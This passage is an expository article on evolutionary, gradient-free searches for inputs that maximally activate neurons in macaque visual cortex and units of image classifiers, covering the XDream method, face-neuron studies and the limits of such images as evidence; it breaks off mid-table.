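# Evolutionary search for inputs that strongly activate black-box AI units

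## How a search without gradients finds inputs that excite a unit

Activation maximisation is the search for an input that makes one chosen part of a neural network, living or artificial, respond as strongly as possible. Neuroscientists apply it to cells in the visual cortex of monkeys, and machine-learning researchers apply it to components of image classifiers and language models. Most versions for artificial networks need gradients, which describe how each small change to the input would change the response. Calculating gradients requires the network's weights (its learned connection strengths), so no one can do it for a brain, and outsiders cannot do it for an AI model whose developer keeps the weights private. An evolutionary search avoids gradients by trying a batch of inputs, measuring the response to each, building new inputs from the most successful ones and repeating the process.

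A unit is anything in such a system that returns one number for an input. It can be a neuron, a channel of an image network (one filter applied across the whole picture), a learned direction in a language model's internal vectors, or an output such as a classifier's score for "goldfish". The number is the unit's activation, which for a biological neuron is its firing rate.

The practice of inferring a unit's function from the inputs that activate it most comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its primary visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly when an edge had a particular orientation (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*). Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus, and they took this one as evidence that the cell detects edges.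 Later, similar work found cells further along the visual pathway that respond to faces. An input that strongly activates a unit suggests a hypothesis about what the unit does, but the hypothesis may be wrong.

### Collecting the top examples from a dataset

The usual way to find inputs that strongly activate a unit is to run a large collection of ordinary inputs through the network and pick those with the highest activations. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the common method for language models, where a second language model often reads the top examples and writes a short description of what they share.

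Searching a fixed collection of pictures can find only what the collection contains, and a small sample usually misses the best picture in it. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) reports an example from the goldfish output unit of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The highest activation was 30.67 among 10,000 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, compared with 40.55 among all 1,431,167 photographs. Across units, the highest activation in a random sample grew only about as fast as the logarithm of the sample's size, so showing a few thousand more pictures raises the maximum only slightly.

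The same paper defines relative activation as a unit's response to an input divided by its highest response in a large reference set of natural inputs. The best of the 10,000 goldfish candidates scores about 0.76, and no photograph from the reference set can score above 1. An input that scores above 1 is a super stimulus, and an evolutionary search produced one for this unit.

A unit in a language model can seem inactive because the dataset lacks text that activates it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features at a time, and each feature it learns is called a latent. In some autoencoders for Gemma-2, an open-weight Google model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues counted up to 29% of latents as "dead", meaning that nothing in the reference text activated them. They took 1,850 such latents, used the model's internals to work out which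 words each one promotes or suppresses, and built prompts from those words. The prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds) and 9.1% of those in the feed-forward layers. This method requires access to the model's weights, which an outsider testing a closed model does not have.

The examples in a dataset that most activate a unit can also be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Its top examples among 164,246 Quora questions were about the meaning of various songs. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, they began with a date and described a historical event. In a sample of sentences from novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and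 pockets. Across 25 neurons and four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. They also tested random directions in BERT's vector space, which there was no reason to think were meaningful. Annotators agreed that a pattern was present in 82% of the sets of top sentences for these directions, compared with 80% for the neurons and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents that theme.

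Even a correct top example can fail to show which feature excites a unit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch excited it.

### The search loop

Researchers can make a strong input instead of picking one from a collection. Changing pixels one at a time works poorly, because even a small colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels has more than 150,000 values, and nearly every combination of them looks like static. Researchers therefore use a generator, a trained network that turns a vector (a list of numbers) into an image, a text or another input for the unit. The vectors it accepts form its latent space, where nearby points usually give similar inputs. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) introduced searching a generator's latent space for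 a unit's preferred input, using vectors of 4,096 numbers. That search still used gradients, computed from the unit back through the image to the vector.

XDream, the method of 2019 that Xiao and Kreiman tested at length, keeps the generator and drops the gradients. One round goes as follows.

1. Propose a batch of vectors. The first batch is random, and by default it holds 20.
2. Generate an input from each vector.
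3. Present each input to the unit and record one score. In the monkey experiments of Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, the score is the mean firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appears.
4. Select and vary. Vectors with high scores become the parents of the next batch.
5. Go back to the second step with the new batch. A typical run on a classifier unit lasts 500 rounds, or 10,000 images.

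*Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes a genetic algorithm for the fourth step, which makes new vectors from the scored ones. Each scored vector gets the weight exp((y − m)/k), where y is its score, m is the lowest score in the batch, and k is the standard deviation of the scores divided by a selectivity setting, which is 2 by default. With that default, a vector that scores one standard deviation above another gets about 7.4 times its weight. To make a new vector, the algorithm draws two parents with probabilities proportional to their weights, copies half of the numbers from one parent and half from the other, and then adds random noise to half of the result. The algorithm uses the unit's scores but no information about how the unit computes its response. Other search algorithms use different rules for this step.

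In symbols, the search aims at

z* = argmax E[f(G(z))]

Here z is a vector in the latent space and G is the generator, so G(z) is the input made from that vector. The function f is the unit, and f(G(z)) is its activation. E is the expected value, the average over many presentations of the same input. We average because a neuron can respond differently to the same picture each time, and a language model that samples its words can give different answers to the same prompt. A classifier unit returns the same number every time, so averaging makes no difference. Argmax selects z*, the vector with the highest average activation, and G(z*) is the preferred input.

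The search can reach only inputs that G can produce, and it most readily reaches those that G produces easily. This bias is called the generator's image prior. For example, a generator trained on photographs of single objects will tend to return an object whatever the unit responds to. A real run also returns the best vector it tried, which may not be z*. Xiao and Kreiman found that starting from the photographs that most excited a unit, instead of from random vectors, somewhat raised the final activation in the later layers of CaffeNet, so 10,000 images had not always been enough to reach the maximum activation.

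### What the searcher can read

The loop needs only black-box access, in the broad sense that someone can submit inputs and get numbers back without seeing weights or gradients. The available responses vary widely, and they determine which units a search can target.

The most informative kind of black-box access lets the searcher read internal activations but not compute gradients. An electrode in a monkey's brain gives this kind of access, and so would an AI developer who let outsiders read chosen activations while keeping the weights on its own servers. The searcher can then target any unit whose activation it can read.

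A searcher with access only to output scores can see a classifier's probability for each label, or a language model's log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The searcher can't measure units inside the network, but the scores are finely graded, so the search can detect a slight improvement and build on it.

If the system returns only an answer, such as a label or a piece of text, the searcher has to construct a score from it, for instance by asking the same question twenty times and counting how often a certain word appears. If every candidate in the batch scores zero, the searcher has no basis for selecting some over others.

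AI auditors use "black-box" more narrowly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to access through queries and outputs. "Grey-box" access adds activations or sampling probabilities, and "white-box" access adds weights, gradients and the ability to retrain the model. The paper lists gradient-free attacks among the techniques that need only queries, while attacks guided by probabilities need grey-box access.

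In practice, outsiders seldom get more than the auditors' lowest level of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict external evaluators to outputs, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as highly limited. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use even log-probabilities to reconstruct details of a model's size and architecture, which gives companies a reason to withhold them.

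Output scores have become scarcer on closed language models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onward, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, and found that 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities. A search of a leading closed model may therefore have to rely on the model's answers alone.

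### Strong inputs that mislead

A search that rewards only high activation will accept any image that produces it. Nguyen and colleagues show an image from an activation-maximising search with no image prior. CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured noise. Such an input is an adversarial artefact, meaning that it activates the unit strongly through patterns that tell us little about how the unit responds to ordinary inputs. A generator removes the crudest artefacts by making raw noise hard to produce, but a natural-looking image can still excite a unit for an irrelevant reason.

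Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated the problem by building a unit with two behaviours. It responded to feathers in natural photographs, but to doughnuts when a small added detector classified an image as the product of activation maximisation. The search therefore returned a doughnut. When they fitted such circuits across the whole output layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Because such a circuit is unlikely to occur naturally, they also checked an ordinary, unaltered network and found that it processes synthesised images along largely different paths from natural images. They also proved that no one can guarantee the reliability of such synthesised images for a network about which nothing else is known. Their images came from gradient-based methods, but the problem also applies to evolutionary search, because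 one can learn little about a function's overall shape from its highest point, whichever method found it.

Another difficulty is that many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence of such units in brains as well as in artificial networks. One proposed explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features must share neurons. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate these features. A single run of the search on a polysemantic unit may move towards inputs that match one of its features and reveal nothing about the others.

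Polysemanticity is hard to establish. Wang and Ponce describe how one visual neuron might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The neuron may serve unrelated purposes, or the three pictures may share some local detail, such as a curve or a repeated edge, that people overlook because they see whole objects. Their experiments favour the shared-detail explanation for many of the neurons they recorded, but don't rule out the other.

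### Four questions for every experiment

A high-scoring picture or sentence is therefore only the start of a finding. Xiao and Kreiman caution that even a varied set of optimal stimuli does not fully characterise a neuron. Four questions help to judge how much an experiment has established.

1. Is the input strong? Relative activation gives the answer as a number, but the number depends on the reference set. Beating the best of a few hundred photographs is much easier than beating the best of 1.4 million.

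2. Is it rare in ordinary data? If one picture in fifty excites a unit almost as much, browsing would have done the job. A fair comparison gives random sampling the same number of presentations as the search.

3. Does it predict responses to other inputs? *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats this as a basic test of any explanation: state what the unit responds to, predict its activation on new inputs, and check. In the version that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use, a language model reads the description of a feature and writes five sentences that should activate it and five that should not. The description passes if the first five have the higher mean activation. A description drawn from an adversarial artefact should fail.

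4. Does it show something not already known? The interesting prize is a hidden feature, a property of inputs that a unit responds to and that its label and known examples do not reveal. Goldfish colours in an image evolved for a goldfish unit confirm that the search works and teach nothing new about the unit. A neuron in a monkey's visual cortex comes without a label, and there the comparison is with what decades of hand-picked pictures had already shown.

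## Evolving images for neurons in the monkey brain

Inferotemporal cortex (IT) is a late stage in the part of the primate brain that recognises objects by sight. Decades ago, physiologists chose pictures to show monkeys and discovered that some IT neurons fire strongly at hands or faces. This approach finds only features that someone thinks of testing, and there are too many possible images to test them all. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) put the number of possible black-and-white images in a patch of just 100 by 100 pixels at about 10 to the power of 3,010. An evolutionary search uses the few hours of recording time to test variations of the images that have made the neuron fire most strongly so far.

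### Evolving solid shapes

Charles Connor's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran such searches a decade earlier, without an image generator. For *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex* (2008), Yamane, Carlson and colleagues recorded from single IT neurons while two monkeys looked at computer-drawn solid shapes. The first generation was 50 randomly deformed ellipsoids. Shapes that made the neuron fire more were more likely to become parents, and a program made their descendants by changing part or all of the parent's surface. After a typical run of eight to ten generations of 50 shapes, the most effective shapes for a neuron shared some local structure, such as a sharp point at the upper right, but varied elsewhere.

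The laboratory wanted to model each neuron's responses, and a single best shape was not enough for that, so the search also kept sampling shapes that produced weak responses. Yamane and colleagues described every shape as a set of about 240 surface fragments, each with a curvature, an orientation and a position. They fitted a formula that predicts firing from how closely a shape's fragments match two that the neuron prefers. One neuron responded to a ridge facing the viewer together with a hollow facing upwards, but stopped responding when the researchers removed shading and stereo depth, leaving a flat silhouette.

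When time allowed, they ran the search again from new random shapes. For one neuron, the formula fitted to each run predicted the responses in the other, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. Results were more modest across the whole sample, where 95 of 250 neurons yielded formulas that passed the statistical tests. On average, these formulas accounted for 32% of the explainable variation in firing.

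In 2011, Carlson and colleagues, from the same laboratory, used the approach to evolve flat shapes for neurons in V4, an area between the first stage of visual cortex and IT. In their 2013 review, *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, DiMattina and Zhang single out Connor's experiments because the algorithm found effective shapes in a space where most shapes evoke no response, and found similar ones on repeated runs.

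The drawback is that a search over shape parameters can find only shapes. Yamane and colleagues used solids with no surface texture and a single colour, chosen for each neuron at the start. If a neuron responds to a pink patch with dark spots, such a search can reveal at most its sensitivity to the patch's outline.

### The XDream experiments

Ponce and colleagues searched the latent space of an image generator instead of the shape parameters. They recorded from IT in six macaques, and from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in a seventh. Most of the animals had permanent electrode arrays, so the researchers could return to the same recording site on another day. Some electrodes picked up a single neuron and others the combined firing of several neighbouring neurons, and either kind of recording can guide a search.

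During a session the monkey kept its gaze on a small spot in return for drops of water or juice. Each picture looked about as wide as two fingers held at arm's length. Pictures appeared for 100 milliseconds each, with a blank screen for 100 to 200 milliseconds between them. A picture's score was the firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared, minus the background rate.

The first generation held 40 vectors, which the generator turned into blurry grey textures. The ten best vectors in each generation passed unchanged to the next. The other 30 were new vectors, each of which took about three-quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other. Each number also had a one-in-four chance of a random change. The ten survivors appeared on the screen again and got a fresh measurement, so a picture that had scored well by luck would tend to drop out. A run lasted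 up to 250 generations and took one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the spot.

Each generation also included 40 reference pictures of faces, bodies, places and simple line drawings, mixed in with the synthetic ones. They provided a comparison for the synthetic pictures and a check on the recording, since a neuron's firing can drift over a session for reasons unrelated to the pictures.

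One posterior IT neuron, Ri-10, at first responded more to the reference pictures than to the textures. During the search, its fitted response to the synthetic pictures rose by 51.5 spikes per second, while its response to the reference pictures fell by 15.5, presumably because it adapted to repeated stimulation. The final pictures showed a brown object topped by a smaller, rounded, pink or brown region with several small dark spots, all on a plain background. Two days later the researchers tested the same neuron with 2,550 natural images. Five of the ten most effective images showed the head and torso of a monkey, and the least effective showed inanimate or straight-edged objects.

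### How strong the evolved images were

The response to the synthetic pictures changed significantly in 45 of the 46 experiments in IT. The average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. The response to the reference pictures changed by −11 to +9 spikes per second, so a general rise in excitability cannot explain the increase.

The comparison with natural images was less one-sided. The best evolved picture and the best reference picture produced significantly different responses in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the evolved picture produced the stronger response in 24 of those. The other 21 experiments showed no significant difference. About half of the searches therefore produced a clear super stimulus, relative to a small reference set of either 108 or 2,550 pictures.

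In each generation, the reference pictures were shown as often as the synthetic ones, but there were far fewer different reference pictures. A full run of 250 generations, with 30 new vectors in each generation after the first, produces 7,510 synthetic pictures. The best of 7,510 photographs might have activated the neurons more strongly than some of the evolved pictures did, and the best of the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet might have outperformed more of them. Nobody can run that comparison on a monkey, which is one reason tests on image classifiers are useful.

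*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (Rose, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, gives a better estimate of how often the search succeeds. It reports 252 experiments in two monkeys, using a different search algorithm and reference pictures that had already excited the site strongly. In IT, the final pictures excited the site more than the first generation did in 71% of experiments in one monkey and 83% in the other, and more than the reference pictures did in 61% and 55%. At the border between V1 and V2, the final pictures outperformed the reference pictures in 97% and 89% of experiments. IT sites took about 17 generations to reach half of their final response, compared with 11 at the V1/V2 border. Rose and colleagues attribute this to IT neurons responding to more specific features, which a search takes longer to assemble. A search that stops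 when the monkey loses interest is therefore more likely to be incomplete in IT than in V1.

### Checks on what the images reveal

Ponce and colleagues checked in several ways whether the visible content of a picture is what excites the neuron. They first repeated the search at the same sites. Three runs on Ri-10 on different days all ended with a brown object topped by a rounded, spotted region, though the pictures were not identical. Repeated runs on another site produced a black dot on a tan background, just left of where the monkey was looking. Those on a third site produced a tan area with two large black dots side by side and a light area below.

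These descriptions rely on human judgment, so the researchers also measured the distance between pictures in several ways. They tested whether a distance threshold could separate pairs evolved at the same site from pairs evolved in different animals. With the best measure, the threshold worked about as accurately as it did for pictures evolved for units of two image classifiers. But there were only 28 same-site pairs, so the test could easily have missed a difference between brains and classifiers.

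A feature that recurs across the evolved pictures is not there by chance, but it may come from the generator rather than the neurons. Many of the pictures had a patch of the same shape at the centre right. The patch also appeared in some simulated runs without a monkey, and the researchers traced it to mode collapse, a common fault in which a generator produces the same output for many different vectors. Most of the electrodes were in the right half of the brain, which processes the left half of the view, so the recorded neurons had little influence on the right half of the picture. Ponce and colleagues advise readers to cover that half. The patch was easy to spot because it appeared where the neurons had little influence, and a generator bias in the left half would be much harder to notice.

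The team could check the search in V1, because experimenters can directly measure a neuron's preferred orientation there with striped patterns called gratings. They ran six searches, starting from textures, at four V1 sites and analysed the small central part of each final picture, about 0.8 degrees across, that fell within the site's receptive field (the region of the view to which it responds). The orientations in that part matched the preferences measured with gratings, with a mean correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data. The match was statistically significant in five of the six experiments. The searches had thus recovered a property that Hubel and Wiesel's method had established long before. This does not guarantee that the same search works in IT, where the features are more complicated and not known in advance.

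For IT, the most important check was whether photographs that resemble an evolved picture excite the neuron more than photographs unlike it. To measure resemblance, the team correlated the activations that two pictures produced in fc6, a late, 4,096-unit layer of the image classifier AlexNet. For one evolved picture, the hundred closest photographs in a set of 100,300 had an average correlation of 0.38 with it, and the hundred farthest averaged −0.14. The nine closest showed cats, dogs and monkeys, and the farthest showed places, textures made of straight lines, and objects with long straight edges.

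In three animals, the researchers evolved a picture, found the ten photographs nearest to it, ten at a middle distance and the ten farthest, and showed all of them to the same neuron in the same session. The evolved pictures produced the highest responses, followed by the nearest photographs, then the middle and farthest ones. In the typical experiment for each animal, the response fell by between 5.7 and 21.1 spikes per second with each step away from the evolved picture.

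This is real predictive success on pictures that played no part in the search, but the test is coarse, because knowing only that a neuron responds more to animals than to buildings would be enough to get the same ranking. A stricter test would be whether the evolved picture predicts responses among photographs of animals, or whether it predicts better than the photograph that most strongly activated the neuron. The measure of resemblance is also not neutral, because the generator had learned to produce images from fc6 activations.

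Ponce and colleagues also tried a method, used by many laboratories, that fits a computer model to a neuron's responses to photographs and then uses the model's gradients to design a picture that should strongly excite the neuron. Their model combined AlexNet's fc6 activations to predict the firing rate. At two recording sites in one monkey, the pictures designed this way excited the neurons less than the evolved ones did. A similar model predicted responses to new photographs reasonably well but underestimated responses to evolved pictures. The evolved pictures evidently contained something that affected the neurons but that a model fitted to about 2,500 photographs did not capture. Either a hidden feature or an adversarial artefact would have this effect.

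### Masked staff, and tolerance to change

The search generally succeeded, but one site in a monkey called Ge responded slightly more to photographs than to anything the search produced. The difference averaged four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum rate. The photographs showed a member of the animal-care staff who visited the monkeys every day in a protective mask and gown, and the evolved pictures somewhat resembled this person. Because monkeys are not born with neurons tuned to surgical masks, Ponce and colleagues take this as a sign that experience shapes what IT neurons respond to.

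The photographs were already in the reference set, so browsing alone had found the preference. The search added a picture that might separate the features that mattered from the rest of the scene. However, the people who judged the resemblance knew which photograph had come first. Other work also supports the idea that experience matters. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone report in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* that neurons which seem to respond to one category, such as faces or bodies, are also sensitive to how objects usually occur together in the animal's surroundings. A neuron might therefore respond to a mask and gown because a familiar face usually comes with them.

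IT neurons normally keep their preferences when an object moves, grows or turns. To test whether this holds for evolved pictures, Ponce and colleagues showed two monkeys three natural and three evolved pictures at three positions, three sizes and four rotations. Within each set of three, they checked whether the order of the pictures, ranked by a neuron's response, stayed the same. The order was less stable for the evolved pictures. They suggest that a neuron tolerates less change when the picture is closer to its optimum, so measured tolerance depends partly on how strongly the test pictures activate the neuron.

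A more mundane explanation is possible. The three natural pictures came from the near, middle and far groups, which by design produced very different responses. The three evolved pictures all came from the final generation, so their responses were probably similar. Small random variations are much more likely to reorder similar responses than widely spaced ones.

### Face neurons and pictures that do not look like faces

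Physiologists had already classified many of the neurons in these experiments as face neurons, which are IT neurons that fire much more at faces than at other objects. They have long argued about whether such neurons represent the concept of a face or respond to visual features that faces usually have. If the neurons respond to features, they should fire just as strongly when those features appear without a face. Clocks and round fruit were known to excite face neurons moderately, but never as much as faces did, so those who thought the neurons represented the concept could discount those responses.

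Evolved pictures excite face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces do. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, therefore asked people what the pictures look like. They reasoned that if a face neuron represents faces as such, the picture that excites it most should look as much like a face as the generator can make it.

They scored each neuron with the index (F − N)/(F + N), where F is its average response to faces and N its average response to other objects, both measured above the background rate. A neuron that responds three times as much to faces as to other objects scores 0.5, and they counted neurons scoring above 0.5 as face neurons. They left out the posterior part of IT, where face neurons are known to respond to a single eye, which made the test harder to pass. The main analysis used 39 pictures evolved for face neurons and 47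 evolved for neurons that responded less to faces than to other objects.

If the generator cannot draw realistic faces, this could distort the results. As a control, the researchers found the vectors whose images most closely matched photographs of faces. These "stylised" faces show what a face looks like when the generator draws it.

People recruited online then took part in six experiments. Some typed a single word for each picture. For the pictures evolved for face neurons, the most common word was "monkey", at 14%, followed by "dog" and "art" at 5% each and "face" at 4%. When participants had to choose among five categories, including "face", they chose "face" for 44% of these pictures, compared with 27% of pictures evolved for the other neurons and 97% of photographs of faces. In a comparison that used no words, participants judged the pictures evolved for face neurons to be about as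 similar to dogs as to human faces.

In the remaining three experiments, Bardon and colleagues asked participants directly about faces. Participants said whether a picture contained a face, rated its "faceness" from 1 to 5, or clicked on the mouth, guessing if necessary. The researchers measured the spread of the clicks using entropy, which is zero when everyone clicks in the same place.

| Pictures | Said there was a face | Mean faceness (1–5) | Spread of clicks on the mouth |
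|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Stylised faces | 84% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

On all three measures, the pictures evolved for face neurons were much closer to the objects than to the faces. The generator's style cannot explain this, because people easily recognised the stylised faces. The species of the faces is not a simple explanation either, because people gave photographs of monkey faces ratings of 3 or more, so pictures that plainly looked like monkey faces should have scored higher than 1.6. Still, the pictures evolved for face neurons looked slightly more like faces than those evolved for other neurons, and the difference was statistically significant in most of the experiments.

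Among natural images, a face neuron's firing rate rose with the image's faceness rating, with an average correlation of 0.44. Evolved pictures did not fit this pattern, because they produced very high firing despite very low ratings. For one neuron, firing averaged 64 spikes per second above background for evolved pictures, 26 above for human faces, and 4 below for other objects. Tests with natural images alone would have missed this exception and could have suggested that the neuron measures how much a picture looks like a face.

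Bardon and colleagues point out that the neurons belonged to monkeys but the judges were human. A monkey might see a face where a person sees a brown smudge, and monkeys can't be asked to describe an image in one word. They also acknowledge that a population of neurons could represent the concept of a face even if no single neuron does.

### Illusory faces

Photographs of objects that look like faces can test the same idea without a generator. People see faces in plug sockets, peppers and fried eggs, an illusion called pareidolia. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) showed eight monkeys 100 photographs that create this illusion and 100 of similar objects that don't. Sites in IT that responded strongly to real faces also tended to respond more to the illusory faces than to the matched objects.

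These neurons seem to respond to more than the face that people see in the pictures. The researchers tested this by cutting each picture into quarters and shuffling them, which destroys the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth but keeps every part. People's average rating of how easily they could see a face, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 7.2 to 1.8. The neurons' preference for the illusory-face pictures over the matched objects kept 37% of its original size in central IT and 57% in anterior IT. In people who said they had never mentally put the pieces back in order, the same measure fell to 15%.

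Shuffling also moves each part to a new position, so the team then showed the quarters one at a time. The quarters containing the "eyes" of the illusory face, which are just egg yolks or holes in a belt when seen alone, preserved about 75% of the neurons' preference, compared with 15.5% for people. People's ratings of how face-like the whole pictures looked explained at most about 2% of the variation in the responses of face-selective sites.

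That last figure seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.44 that Bardon and colleagues found, probably because the two studies used different kinds of pictures. Bardon and colleagues used pictures ranging from real faces to ordinary objects, and across such a range almost anything typical of faces will rise with the rating. Sharma and colleagues compared illusory faces with one another, and one illusory face can look more face-like than another without containing more suitable parts.

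They also fitted a model to each site's responses to objects without real or illusory faces, and used it to predict how strongly the site would prefer the illusory faces. Across sites, the predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.71 in central IT and 0.76 in anterior IT. The neurons' responses to ordinary objects contained most of the information needed to explain their responses to illusory faces. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* describes a similar result for real faces. The researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between photographs of different macaques, and found that neurons in two anterior face regions responded mainly to the separate features and very little to combinations of them.

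These findings weaken one conclusion from the 2019 experiments. Ponce and colleagues noticed that searches guided by IT neurons usually produced intact objects with several features arranged in space, not scattered parts. They took this as evidence that the neurons need the parts in context. But their generator was trained on photographs, most of which show whole objects, and it may add a body to a pair of dark spots whether or not the neuron needs one. If Sharma and colleagues are right that the parts account for most of the neurons' response, then much of the object in an evolved picture could come from the image prior.

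### Evolved pictures as discoveries

Physiologists treat these pictures as discoveries mainly because nobody specified what the search should look for. It began with grey textures and used only firing rates as feedback, yet it found the right orientations in V1 and animal features in parts of IT that respond to animals. It also produced shapes that match no familiar object, such as a small black square, or something black with orange below it. An experimenter choosing pictures by hand would probably not have tried these. Rose and colleagues also found that the evolved pictures resembled the parts of natural scenes that the monkeys chose to look at.

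An evolved picture can look strange and still show what a neuron responds to. Ponce and colleagues suggest that a neuron may fire more the further a feature goes in one direction, as when a caricature exaggerates a nose. The strongest picture would then be more extreme than anything the animal sees in life. DiMattina and Zhang describe a theorem with a similar implication. It applies to layered networks in which each neuron's output rises with its input, no layer is larger than the one before it, and the connections between layers are not degenerate. A neuron's response in such a network cannot have an isolated peak inside the range of permitted stimuli, so the best stimulus must lie at the edge of what the equipment allows. If IT neurons behave like this, an evolved picture shows the direction in which the response increases, but the screen and the generator determine where the search stops.

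A neuron's response may also have no single peak because the neuron ignores some property of a picture, such as its exact position. Many pictures then activate it equally well, and separate runs will end at different ones. DiMattina and Zhang note that no experiment can prove that a stimulus is the best possible one. We should therefore expect runs to differ, and give much weight only to the features that recur across them.

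If the evolved pictures were adversarial artefacts, they would not reveal what neurons represent. Bardon and colleagues treat a non-face that strongly excites a face neuron as a counterexample to the view that the neuron represents faces. But a neuron that detects faces well in daily life could still respond strongly to some non-faces, like the classifier that labelled coloured noise a bell pepper. The evolved pictures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The study of illusory faces makes the feature account more plausible, because it used ordinary photographs that no search had tuned to exploit a weakness. It does not explain why evolved pictures excite some neurons so much more than faces do.

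The picture's content may also come from the generator rather than the neuron. Wang and Ponce later tested this by using the same neurons' responses to guide searches through two different generators. When a recording combines several neighbouring neurons, the final picture may suit one of them, or be a compromise that is ideal for none.

The method also assumes that a neuron has one fixed preference. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that face neurons switch rapidly from a code suited to detecting faces to one suited to telling individuals apart. The XDream experiments counted all the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds. If the switch falls within that window, the search was maximising a mixture of two responses, and separate searches on early and late spikes might produce different pictures for the same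 neuron.

Finally, a person has to describe the picture in words. A researcher who knows that the neuron is in a face region can easily call the picture "face-like", but people who knew nothing about the neurons mostly typed something else. Sharma and colleagues warn that describing a neuron by what humans see in the pictures that activate it most strongly can project human perception onto it. Connor's laboratory avoided much of this problem by varying the effective shapes and fitting a formula to the responses, including weak ones. Experimenters could vary evolved pictures in the same way, for example by erasing, moving or recolouring the dark spots in the picture for Ri-10 and measuring how much of the response remains.

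## The same search on units of image classifiers

Image classifiers let researchers compare an evolved image with the best of more than a million photographs, a comparison missing from the monkey recordings. Units in a classifier's output layer also have labels, so researchers know roughly what a search should find.

### From gradients to scores

The generator that Ponce and colleagues used on monkeys came from research on classifiers. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained it to rebuild photographs from the activations they produce in fc6, a late layer of CaffeNet. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* then used gradients to adjust the generator's input vector so as to raise

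Φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here y is the vector, G(y) is the image made from it, and Φ is the unit's activation. The second term, with λ set to 0.005, slightly penalizes long vectors. The method also keeps each number in y within a range based on the values that real photographs produce.

At every step, the gradient gives the direction to change each of the vector's 4,096 numbers to increase the unit's activation. XDream gets only one score per image, so it needs thousands of images.

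The 2016 experiments also tested whether the images show what the unit responds to or only what the generator tends to produce. The researchers trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary and half altered. For one network they cut the altered photographs into quarters and rearranged them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the pictures. The same generator was used for all three, and the images for units trained on altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail. The generator evidently doesn't force every image into an intact, naturally coloured object. This somewhat eases the worry that the whole objects in the monkeys' evolved pictures came from the image prior. The evidence is limited because these were output units trained on the altered pictures, and a gradient guided the search.

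The method produced less clear images for GoogLeNet and ResNet, whose architectures differ from CaffeNet's, either because the generator suited them less well or because gradients degrade in deeper networks. It also produced poor images of human and animal faces. The researchers found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

Still, the synthesised images sometimes added to what photographs had shown. In a network trained to classify scenes, one unit responded to television screens, and the synthesised images suggested that it also responded to people on television.

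### Tests on 2,800 units

Xiao and Kreiman ran XDream on CaffeNet, two versions of ResNet and three networks from the Inception family. They also tested PlacesCNN, which has CaffeNet's architecture but was trained on photographs of scenes. In each network they chose an early, a middle and a late layer plus the output layer, and took 100 units from each. Every search used 10,000 images, and the reference set was all of ImageNet.

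For the goldfish unit, the evolved image far outscored the photographs.

| Image | Activation | Relative activation |
|---|---|---|
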